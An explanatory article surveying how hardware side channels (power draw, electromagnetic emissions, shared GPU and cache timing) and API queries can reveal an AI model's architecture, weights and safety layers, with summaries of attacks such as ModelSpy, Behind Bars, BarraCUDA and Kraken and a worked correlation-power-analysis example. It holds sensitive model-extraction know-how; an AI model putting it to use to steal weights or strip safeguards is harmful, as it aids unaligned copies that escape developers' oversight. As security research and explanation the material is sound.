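# What Hardware Signals and Queries Reveal About an AI Model's Alignment

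## What counts as alignment-relevant information, and how can it leak?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models in data centres and sell access to the answers, but keep the models themselves secret. Information about the models can still leak. The chips that run a model draw power and emit radio waves in patterns that depend on the computation, other programs on the same machine can detect the model's use of shared memory, and the answers contain information about the system that produced them.

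Most research on these leaks treats the model as intellectual property and measures how much of it a competitor could take. AI safety raises the narrower question of what the leaks reveal about developers' work to make their models refuse dangerous requests. *Alignment-relevant information* is anything that shows how a developer made a model safe, or that would help someone build an unsafe version. Some of this information is plain text and some is billions of numbers, and the two leak in very different ways.

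### How developers build and serve a model

A model's *architecture* is the layout of its layers, including their kinds, sizes, number and order. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on. Most leading models are transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Companies make their own design choices within that family, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercial providers do not publish them. An attacker who had the architecture would know the model's size and could build an untrained model with the same design.

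The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and together they determine its behaviour. Developers first set them in pre-training, by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An attacker with both the weights and the architecture could run, study and retrain the model in private.

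Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge of the world but hasn't been specifically trained in what to refuse. Developers then refine it in post-training by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding or penalising its own attempts, often based on human ratings. *Safety training* is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's values. It adjusts the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of chemistry and French, so there is no separate safety file to steal. The example answers, written principles and scoring rules used in training do exist separately from the weights. An attacker who had them would know which behaviours the developer rewarded and which it penalised, and could make a fair guess at which situations the training covered poorly.

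The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input. It is ordinary text that the model processes with each conversation. An attacker who obtained it would learn what the developer wants the model to do and avoid in that one product, but little about how training made the model obey.

*Filters* are programs outside the model that inspect its inputs and outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's filters as "separate AI systems" that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. A request about hacking or virology goes to a weaker model instead. An attacker who had the filters would know which topics trigger them and roughly how far a request can go before it is flagged. Fable 5.2, a later version, still runs such checks on every request, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models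 in your conversation with Fable models* says that attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright.

Anthropic released a second model, Claude Mythos 5, on the same day to a small group of security organisations. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted, so Anthropic expected the two to show a similar level of alignment. Safety training is part of the weights, while the filters run on the developer's servers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering of safeguards defence in depth, meaning that if one fails, others remain in place. Someone who stole the weights would get past several layers at once but would still have to deal with the safety training.

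### What a side channel is

A *side channel* is an unintended signal that depends on what a system is processing. *Smile, you’re ̶o̶n̶ ̶c̶a̶m̶e̶r̶a̶ being listened to* (Hernandez, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, illustrates this with the film thief who opens a safe by listening to the lock. The lock makes sounds as it turns, and those sounds depend on the combination. *Side-Channel Attack*, a definition from the US standards agency NIST, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as typical sources.

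The idea comes from code-breaking. Hernandez traces the modern field to 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes over certain encryption steps can reveal the secret key. In 1999 Kocher published a similar result for power consumption. Language models make a much larger target than keys. A key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a neural network may hold billions of numbers, and Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, note that the leakage can differ from one layer to the next. Hernandez also knows of no side-channel attack that anyone has exploited at large scale, which is worth remembering when reading laboratory results. (The two most famous chip flaws of this type, Spectre and Meltdown, still cost industry an estimated several billion dollars to fix.)

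Yan (2025), in *Covert and Side Channels*, a lecture at MIT, sorts side channels into three kinds by what the attacker can observe.

*Physical channels* include power draw and electromagnetic emission. A chip's power draw varies slightly with the data it handles, and moving charges create magnetic fields that an antenna can pick up. A *trace* is one recording of such a signal while the model processes one input. A single trace sometimes shows where one layer ends and the next begins. Recovering a weight requires statistics over many traces. The standard method, correlation power analysis, tests which guess at the weight best predicts the measured signal.

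*Microarchitectural channels* arise because programs share hardware. For example, two programs may share a cache, a small, fast store that keeps recently used data close to the processor. Each program can slow the other down, and an attacker running one can infer something about the other's memory use from the pattern of delays. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, leak information in a similar way when they switch between customers' jobs. An attacker can exploit these channels by running code on the same machine, without any measuring equipment.

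*Timing over a network* needs even less, since the attacker only has to measure response times. AI companies speed up their services with shortcuts, and a shortcut that works only for some inputs makes response times differ. One common shortcut, caching, stores the processed form of text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. According to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defending against this leak, audits of commercial services have shown that outsiders can tell from response times when a service is reusing stored text. The three kinds overlap here, because a customer can detect the cache's effect on timing over the network.

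Much of the network research concerns the privacy of users and isn't evidence about models. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied eavesdroppers who can see a customer's encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each packet still tracks the size of the text inside it. From sizes and timings alone, they could tell whether a conversation was about money laundering, with near-perfect results for most of the 28 models they tested. This is a serious privacy problem for the customer, but it reveals nothing about the model's weights or safety training.

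### Learning from the answers instead

An attacker can also use *query-based extraction*, which means learning about a model's internals only from the answers it gives to chosen inputs. Besides text, some services have returned information about the *logits*, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before one is chosen. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three targets for query-based attacks: the model's abilities, its training data and its prompts.

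Copying a model's abilities usually means *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation neither requires nor reveals details of the original's internals, such as how many layers it has. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. That figure covers only the extra training of an existing model, so it doesn't show that 1,000 answers are enough to build one from scratch.

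Side channels and queries therefore require different defenses. Shielding a chip doesn't stop a customer from learning about the model by asking a million questions, and a person with a probe can still take measurements when each customer's questions are limited.

### Where the attacker stands

Which of these routes is open depends on the attacker's position, and four positions cover most of the published work.

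The first is physical possession of the device, which lets the attacker attach instruments to it. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the example of a hospital employee who fits a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its model. Attackers in the surveyed work often also have a second, identical device to practise on.

An attacker who rents space on the same machine is a cloud customer whose program shares a processor with the victim's. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that physical channels are the main threat to devices in the field, while microarchitectural channels suit shared clouds where users upload and run their own code.

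An attacker may also use an antenna to pick up emissions from nearby hardware. Xiao, Feng and colleagues report that their attack, ModelSpy, recovers a network's architecture from a GPU's emissions at a distance of several metres. *Kraken* (2026) presents a proof of concept in which emissions from a language model on a single consumer graphics card remain detectable in the far field, beyond the area immediately around the chip. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who needs only physical proximity, but the probe sat against the circuit board, which in practice is much closer to having the device in hand than to using an antenna from outside. The attack recovered generated words and the gist of users' prompts from a small language model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

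The last position is that of the remote customer, who has an account, sends questions, reads answers and can time them.

| Position | Model on a phone or robot | Model in a lab's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the device | Anyone who buys, borrows or steals one | Staff, contractors and the data centre's operator |
| Renting space on the same machine | Seldom, though another app may share the chip | Only where the lab shares machines with outsiders |
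| Standing near with an antenna | Yes, above all in public places | Only someone who can get close to the racks |
| Remote customer | Only if the device relies on a server | Anyone with an account |

The strongest published attacks and the most valuable models fall largely in different columns of the table. Edge devices, such as phones, robots and cameras, are often within reach of strangers, and Alhalawani and colleagues contrast them with "strictly controlled server environments". But the model on such a device may contain little that is secret. Theirs was Llama 3.2, an *open-weight model*, which means that anyone can download the weights, so the text passing through the device was the only thing worth stealing. A frontier model's weights are worth a great deal, but nearly everyone who might want them has only a remote customer's access. Insiders are an exception, and Horváth and colleagues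 observe that a cloud computing provider is physically close to its customers' models.

### Three kinds of copy

"Stealing a model" can mean several things. An *exact copy* has the same weights as the original. An *approximate copy* has nearly the same weights. A *behavioural copy* gives similar answers but may have different weights and a different architecture.

Queries alone cannot recover the exact weights of many types of network. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) show this for ReLU networks in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. ReLU networks are a common and simple type in which each neuron passes on positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number *c*, and its outgoing weights by 1/*c*, changes the weights but none of the network's answers. An attacker who sees only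 answers can therefore at best recover a *functionally equivalent* network, one that agrees with the original on every possible input. For most practical purposes, that would be as good as an exact copy.

Even this can be infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks 3*k* neurons wide that return a non-zero value on at most a fraction *p*<sup>−*k*</sup> of inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. Finding those inputs takes on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries. For image pixels *p* is 256, so a network only 30 neurons wide could require about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. These networks are contrived, and real ones may be far easier to copy. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A side channel breaks that assumption, which is why physical signals interest people who want the actual weights.

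In simulations, Horváth and colleagues found that errors in recovered weights propagate from layer to layer, so an approximate copy can give badly wrong answers even when its weights are nearly right.

"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" (Jagielski et al., 2019) distinguishes two goals for copying a model's behaviour. Fidelity means matching the original's answers, including its mistakes, while accuracy means getting the right answer whether or not the original did. The distinction matters for safety because someone who wants only a capable model would see a refusal as one more mistake and have no reason to copy it.

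### Two aims that are easy to confuse

An attacker might want to learn how a model was aligned: how its safety training was done, what its system prompt says, and what its filters block and allow. This knowledge could help someone get around the safeguards, or it could equally help a rival developer make its own model safer. An attacker might instead want an *unaligned copy*, which has much of the original's ability and none of its safety behaviour.

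Learning how a model was aligned is separate from copying its abilities. Someone could read every document about a model's safety training and still not have the model, while someone who distils its programming skill may get a useful system without learning how the original was taught to refuse. Anthropic gives the second outcome as its reason for filtering suspected distillation of Fable 5, saying the copied abilities "could be released without the appropriate safeguards". Stolen weights fall in between. They contain the effects of the safety training but not the method that produced them, and the thief would still have to remove those effects.

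The research organisation RAND draws a similar line. It treats algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, separately from the model's weights, and judges the insights harder to protect because they are spread so widely. It counts 44 ways to attack them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, reports that an earlier RAND study counted 38 ways to attack the weights and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote that study. Architecture belongs with the know-how and reveals little about alignment by itself. It matters mainly because every method for reading weights from physical signals in Horváth and colleagues' survey needs the architecture first.

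## What does hardware reveal about a model's architecture?

Hardware signals reveal a model's architecture more readily than its weights. Each kind and size of layer produces its own pattern of chip activity, so an attacker only has to recognise these patterns to recover the architecture, whereas recovering a weight requires reading a number from a noisy signal.

The kind and size of a layer determine how many operations the chip performs, how much data it fetches from memory and how long it takes. Horváth and colleagues attribute the distinctive power patterns of different layers to differences in how they access data. Most deployed networks also follow a few common designs, so the attacker can choose from a short list of likely answers. For example, four activation functions (the formulas that a network applies to each neuron's output) cover nearly all of these networks. For these reasons,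 one or a few traces can be enough to identify the architecture.

A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image recognition, shows how size translates into time. It slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the picture. With a picture *i*<sub>w</sub> wide and *i*<sub>h</sub> high, a kernel *k*<sub>w</sub> wide and *k*<sub>h</sub> high, and a step of *s* pixels, the number of positions *C* and the number of multiplications *M* are:

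*C* = (*i*<sub>w</sub> − *k*<sub>w</sub> + 1)/*s* × (*i*<sub>h</sub> − *k*<sub>h</sub> + 1)/*s*

*M* = *k*<sub>h</sub> × *k*<sub>w</sub> × *C*

Unusual designs are harder to recover than standard ones because the two can produce similar hardware traces, and an attacker may wrongly assume the standard design. Horváth and colleagues ran a 2×2 kernel and a 1×4 kernel on a commercial accelerator chip. On a 224×224-pixel image with a stride of one, the first needs 198,916 multiplications and the second needs 198,016, a difference of less than half a per cent. The two traces looked almost identical, but a slight difference in timing distinguished them. The attacks in their survey assume that all kernels are square, and an attacker who did the same would have misidentified the 1×4 kernel.

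These counts don't depend on the values of the weights. On most hardware, multiplying by 0.31 takes as long as multiplying by 0.32, so the difference shows up only as a tiny variation in power. Recovering weights therefore takes many power traces, and the attacker must also know the network's inputs. The simulated attack in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) uses each recovered weight to work out the next, so errors carry forward. According to the paper, readings from a chip's built-in performance counters have been enough to reverse-engineer architectures but may be too coarse to recover weights.

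### The early attacks

Three projects started the field within about a year. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the activation functions and the weights of small networks running on two microcontrollers, the simple chips inside household devices. These chips perform one operation after another, so an observer can sometimes count the layers in a trace by eye. Counting often fails on GPUs, which perform many operations in parallel.

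*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) shows that a program sharing a processor's cache with a network can narrow down the network's architecture without measuring equipment. Networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and software libraries split each multiplication into blocks that fit in the cache. The program can pick up traces of how many multiplications there are and how large the matrices are, both of which depend on the architecture. For VGG, a well-known image-recognition network, this reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16.

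The third attack, DeepSniffer, first appeared in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019). The attacker opens one device and monitors the traffic between its processor, graphics chip and memory. The attack uses only the addresses of the data, so it works even if the manufacturer has encrypted the data. Opening one device also reveals the architecture used on every other device that runs the same network. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a paper on defences, lists both DeepSniffer and Cache Telepathy as recovering a model's architecture but not its weights.

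*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) extended physical measurement to GPUs, using their magnetic fields. These fields fade quickly with distance, so the sensor had to sit within millimetres of the card's power cable, inside the victim's computer.

### ModelSpy

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a leading security conference. The paper describes a hypothetical attacker who poses as maintenance staff and walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office with an antenna in a backpack.

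The ModelSpy attack works because parts of a GPU, such as its memory clocks and voltage regulators, constantly emit radio waves. As the GPU runs a neural network, bursts of memory access change the strength of those waves, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit speech. Xiao and colleagues model the received signal as a product, *s*<sub>EM</sub>(*t*) = *s*<sub>carrier</sub>(*t*) × *s*<sub>DNN</sub>(*t*). The second factor varies with the network's memory use, which depends on its architecture.

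They trained a neural network to turn the signal back into a list of layers. It labels each moment of the recording with a type of layer and estimates each layer's *hyperparameters*, settings such as its width. Radio recordings are laborious to label, but software can collect and label memory-access records automatically, so most of the training data consisted of these records, taken from 2,300 architectures on the team's own machines. The team completed the training with radio recordings of another 260 architectures and tested the system on 260 more that were not in the training data.

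The targets were five consumer graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory each. The networks had between 2 and 152 layers. Some were variants of familiar image-recognition networks and of BERT, an early Google language model. The team generated the rest at random.

ModelSpy's best-known result is an accuracy of 97.6%, which is the share of time steps in the signal that received the right layer label, averaged over the five cards, with the antenna one metre away by default. Long layers fill more time steps than short ones, so the system can miss many brief layers and still score well. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, a university press release, attaches the number to the model's "core structure", which makes it sound like the share of a design that the attack recovers.

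The sequence of layers that Xiao and colleagues recovered from the radio signal differed from the true one by an average of about 14 insertions, deletions or replacements per 100 layers. The figure was about 9 for BERT variants and 20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. Their hyperparameter estimates were right 94.0% of the time.

The team tested distance, walls and interference on a single card, the RTX 3060 Ti:

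| Condition | Layer type correct | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the target | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Five metres away | about 87% | 81.7% |

Wood and glass, like concrete, made little difference. The team puts the working range at six metres, and at seven metres layer accuracy fell to 42.3%. The hardware and software used for training mattered almost as much as distance. Accuracy averaged 70.5% when the team trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on the other. It fell to 66.9% when they trained it on one popular software library and tested it on another, although training on both libraries solved most of that problem. The attack works best when the attacker knows the victim's hardware and owns the same card.

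The team rebuilt four image-recognition networks from the recovered designs and trained them on a standard set of small images. Each came within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy, but the team had given the copies the same training data and settings as the originals. A real attacker who recovered a design would still need to obtain the data and computing power and train the model.

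It is still unclear whether any of this applies to large language models. BERT uses the same kind of layers as a modern chatbot, and ModelSpy reconstructed its variants well. For Llama, Meta's open-weight family, and for a model labelled "ChatGPT", the paper shows the signals but reports no reconstruction. (The label presumably refers to some openly available relative, since OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its product.) Companies also spread large models across many GPUs, each of which emits its own signal, so a data centre with thousands of chips is a much harder target than a desktop computer behind a wall. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas might separate the signals, but they leave the experiment to future work. The early signs of far-field leakage from a language model in *Kraken* also come from a single card.

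The paper proposes two defences. The first is to jam the signal with radio noise, as the Wi-Fi router did by accident, but the leakage covers such a wide band that jamming it could disrupt Wi-Fi too. The second is to run dummy networks on the same GPU to mask the real one, which slows the service and costs money. Anyone who controls the building could also shield the hardware.

### Neighbours on the same chip

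Cloud tenants can pick up leaked signals without an antenna. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one data-centre GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own processing units, memory and share of the cache. Two studies from 2026 found leaks across these partitions, which Nvidia's documentation presents as strong isolation between customers.

*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) studied the H100 and H200, two Nvidia data-centre chips, and confirmed that one tenant can't push another's data out of the cache, as most cache attacks do. But each time a program starts a new piece of work on the GPU, the chip issues a memory barrier, a command that keeps memory operations in order, and barriers in one partition slightly delay certain operations in the others. A language model starts thousands of these pieces of work while answering a single prompt, with timing that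 depends on its architecture.

The team could tell from that rhythm which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 94.28%. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. They could also tell exactly how many tokens an answer contained in 97.4% of cases, for answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one small model.

The method assumes that the victim handles one prompt at a time, but large services process many together. Gu and colleagues also think such services are less likely to use MIG. Other tenants add noise. The attack on language models didn't work on two older Nvidia chips, because starting a piece of work on them triggers no barrier. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and asked for a three-month embargo, which it lifted in October 2025.

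In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found a different leak in Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which joins a general-purpose processor and a GPU in one module. The module counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory and moves busy regions closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and the software that carries out the moves, so one tenant can learn about another's activity from how long its own moves take. The team identified the running model from among 20 language models with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 72% when they trained the system on one provider's machine and tested it on another's.

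Nvidia replied that the leak is coarse-grained and that the company doesn't consider it a security issue. It added that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require tenants to share it. Nvidia has a point about how coarse the leak is, and the researchers describe most of their results in similar terms, though they expect finer attacks to follow.

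Both attacks choose from a fixed list of models whose traces the researchers recorded in advance. ModelSpy has the much harder task of working out the layout of an unfamiliar network. The models in *Behind Bars* were also public and mostly small, such as the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. An outsider can't record traces in advance from a frontier model that never leaves its developer's servers, so even a perfect classifier of this kind would have no recorded trace of that model to match.

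Two other shared resources also leak information. *Energon* (2025) reports that ordinary GPU power and temperature readings, which programs can often access without special privileges, are enough to infer a transformer's layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of a layer that relate words to one another). *NVBleed* (2025) exploits traffic on the connections between GPUs. This leak could matter more for large models, which must constantly send data over these links.

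### From layers towards weights

The rule that weights don't affect timing has exceptions. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes one in AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in Intel's newer server processors. AMX finishes sooner when the numbers include zeros, apparently because it skips some of the work. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 processor cycles with no zeros and 38,747 with only zeros. A zero weight therefore shortens the response time, even if the model runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor meant to keep other software out.

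The researchers worked out which of 64 weights were zero by sending inputs and timing the responses, reaching complete accuracy after 50 minutes. Intel confirmed the finding. As a fix, the researchers propose keeping the AMX unit permanently active, which raises power use by about 3% to 12%.

The network in this experiment had a single layer, and the attack reveals only whether each weight is zero. The rate works out at 76.8 weights an hour. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would take nearly 1,500 years, assuming the method worked on deeper networks, which the paper doesn't show.

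In an April 2026 review of the field on Computer Architecture Today, Rakin wrote that microarchitectural attacks have recovered architectures "across the board", but that no existing side channel can recover the weights of models with billions of parameters in a scalable and predictable way. The published results support both claims, though the recovered architectures belong to small or public models.

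Rakin also proposed a way around the obstacle. An attacker could collect coarse facts about the weights instead of their exact values. These facts include how many weights are zero, whether each is positive or negative, and how many bits the chip uses to store them. Training could then fill in the rest. The aim would be a model that behaves like the original, at least on the inputs the attacker cares about.

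This is a reasonable research programme, but Rakin proposes it as future work, without an experiment or a model size. The nearest precedent is DeepSteal, an attack Rakin and others published in 2022. It leaks part of a network's weights through Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Rakin later concluded that DeepSteal does not scale to large language models. THOR obtains one of the coarse facts on Rakin's list using 64 weights, without copying the model.

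*Energon* reports a substitute language model with a BERT score above 93, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. The score is weak evidence that the substitute matches the original's abilities on hard tasks. The substitute was also built using facts about the architecture, not the weights. Nobody appears to have shown that coarse information about weights makes a large language model easier to copy.

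Rakin notes that the learning step usually assumes the attacker has some of the original training data, which may not be realistic. Someone with good data and enough computing power could train a model without any side channel, so the coarse facts would be worth collecting only if they saved a substantial part of the training cost.

### What an architecture is worth

How much an attacker gains from learning a model's architecture depends on how ordinary the model is. Many companies deploy a network from a well-known family, sometimes one with publicly available weights. In that case, as Horváth and colleagues point out, an attacker who identifies the architecture can use the public weights as a stand-in for the deployed model. The attacker then has nearly everything, including the results of any safety training the public version received, but all of this was already public. Any changes the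 company made to the weights stay hidden.

Identifying a model can still help someone attack it. Gu and colleagues note that every language model has its own weaknesses, so an attacker who knows which one is running can tailor harmful inputs to it. ModelSpy tested attacks on image classifiers by making small changes to pictures so that a stand-in network mislabeled them, then trying the same pictures on the target classifier. On one set of images, the average success rate was about 31% when the attack combined several standard architectures and about 54% when it used the architecture that ModelSpy had recovered. The experiment doesn't show that knowing the architecture helps someone talk a chatbot out of a refusal, which is a different problem.

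Frontier architectures are trade secrets, and Yan and colleagues argue that stealing one from the cloud could have major commercial value. A rival would learn the number, kinds and widths of the layers and could skip some expensive experiments. Researchers have obtained one of these details, the hidden dimension, from some commercial models through queries alone. The rival would still have to assemble the data and pay for the training run, which is where most of the money goes. None of the hardware attacks described above has recovered the architecture of a frontier model in commercial service.

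A model's architecture doesn't reveal its safety training, whether the model is secret or public, because safety training changes only the weights. A base model and its safety-trained version can have identical layers of identical sizes, so an observer who recovered the layout perfectly couldn't tell from it which one was running. The architecture doesn't include the system prompt either. The prompt makes the input longer, and Gu and colleagues could estimate input length for some models, but the wording can't be recovered from the length.

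These attacks come closest to revealing alignment-relevant information in services that send different requests to different models. Gu and colleagues observe that anyone who can tell which model handled a request learns something about what the request contained. Where switching models is a safety measure, as in Claude Fable 5, an observer on the same hardware could in principle learn that a filter had been triggered. An ordinary customer can learn this by asking a question and seeing which model answers.

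## Can a model's weights be read from power use or electromagnetic signals?

Researchers have read some weights from physical signals, mostly from tiny networks or from the first layer or two of larger ones. No published attack has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from a real device. The usual method easily recovers encryption keys, but most of the disagreement in this field is about how well it works on networks with many layers.

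### How correlation power analysis works

A chip stores numbers as bits, and switching a bit between 0 and 1 uses a little energy, so the chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary with its data. Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses this dependence to test guesses about a secret number, in this case a weight.

The attacker looks for a moment when the chip multiplies a known input by the unknown weight. For every value the weight might have, the attacker calculates the product and predicts the signal's strength. There are two common ways to make this prediction. The *Hamming weight* is the number of bits set to 1 in the product. The *Hamming distance* is the number of bits that flip when the product overwrites the previous contents of the chip's register, a small store for numbers in use. The attacker repeats this for many inputs and picks the value whose predictions best follow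 the rises and falls of the measured signal.

Here is a made-up example in which the secret weight is 5 and the attacker is choosing between 4 and 5:

| Input | Product if the weight is 4 | Bits set | Product if the weight is 5 | Bits set | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 (1100) | 2 | 15 (1111) | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 20 (10100) | 2 | 25 (11001) | 3 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 28 (11100) | 3 | 35 (100011) | 3 | 3.2 |
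| 11 | 44 (101100) | 3 | 55 (110111) | 5 | 4.8 |

The measurements have a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions for 5 and only 0.33 with those for 4, so the attacker picks 5. The measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

*ρ* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*t* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

Here *h* is the predicted number of bits, *t* is the measured signal, and the bars mark averages. The coefficient doesn't depend on units, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses.

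Four measurements are enough in the example because there are only two guesses and almost no noise. A 16-bit weight has up to 65,536 possible values, and most of a real signal has nothing to do with the weight. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, break a chip's power use into four parts:

*P*<sub>total</sub> = *P*<sub>data</sub> + *P*<sub>op</sub> + *P*<sub>const</sub> + *P*<sub>noise</sub>

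A chip's measured power use is the sum of power that depends on the data, power that depends on the type of operation, a constant, and noise. Only a small share of the first two parts comes from the weight under attack, so the attacker has to collect enough power traces for everything else to average out.

A neuron doesn't perform just one multiplication. It multiplies each of its inputs by a different weight and adds up the products. Chips do this as a running sum, and published attacks target that sum:

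*z*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, starting from *z*<sub>0</sub> = 0

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is an input, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight, and *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the total so far. Each step introduces only one new weight. Once the attacker has the first weight, they can calculate the first total, use it to test guesses for the second weight, and repeat this for each remaining weight.

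Attackers usually search for each weight only between −5 and 5, a range with about 35,000 possible 16-bit values. Guessing the weights of a nine-weight kernel one at a time therefore takes about 315,000 tests, compared with roughly 10<sup>41</sup> for guessing all nine together. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the attack works especially well on networks with low-precision weights, since there are fewer values to try.

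Errors in the recovered weights carry forward, especially into the second layer. That layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can't measure directly and has to calculate from the weights recovered so far.

Modern chips also do many multiplications at once. Brosch and colleagues simulated a chip in which several units process the same input simultaneously, each with its own weight. When an attacker measures total power to find one unit's weight, the other units add noise. If the units' activity were unrelated, the signal-to-noise ratio with *n* units would be 1/(*n* − 1), and in the simulations it was close to zero beyond 16 units. CPA can succeed even when this ratio is very low, but Brosch and colleagues conclude from earlier work that total power helps little against highly parallel chips, and that an attacker needs a small probe close to one part of the chip.

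### The weights recovered so far

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of one 32-bit weight from a microcontroller running a network with only 67 weights. They succeeded in 99% of trials with 171 traces and in every trial with 263 or more.

Those low numbers don't include the preparation. The team used a *template attack*, in which the attacker first learns what the signal looks like for each number of set bits. Learning this took 50,000 traces from networks whose weights the team had chosen. The team practised on the same circuit board it later attacked, whereas a real attacker would normally have to practise on a different one. The target was the first weight of the first layer, which is the easiest to recover because the attacker chooses the number it multiplies.

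Even in this favourable setting, a single trace contained little information, because the noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring bit counts. The hardest wrong guesses to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. Computers store the weights in a binary version of scientific notation, and dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent, so most of the bits stay the same.

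GPUs are much harder targets because they run many computations in parallel. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as robots and smart cameras. The boards ran a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. The team assumed that an attacker could open the device, remove its heatsink, place a probe beside the chip and practise on an identical device.

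On the older board, which used 16-bit floating-point weights, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, with up to 20 million traces. On the newer board, which used 8-bit integers, they recovered 316 from the first layer, with up to 3 million. Recording took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one. The team then needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight, which comes to about 40 days for all 9,564 if the work runs one weight at a time. (It can be spread across many processors.)

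In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues concluded that extracting a whole model was beyond their own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. They expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first ones, and they tested a network with random weights rather than trained ones. Three of the five researchers later helped write *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which tests both that expectation and the use of random weights, and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

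*Kraken*, from March 2026, made the measurements far more efficient. It is also the first attack to recover weights from Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia GPU that specialise in multiplying matrices and perform most of a language model's computation. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, which used 8-bit weights and ran on the newer Jetson board.

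*Kraken* improved on *BarraCUDA* by predicting the signal more accurately. A GPU runs its threads (separate streams of calculation) in groups of 32, and the threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs. *BarraCUDA* predicted the power use of one thread and treated the others as noise. *Kraken* adds up the predictions for all the threads that share a weight, which turns much of that noise into signal. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. The same weight is also used at several moments in a single trace, and combining three of these moments reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000 for one weight shown in the paper.

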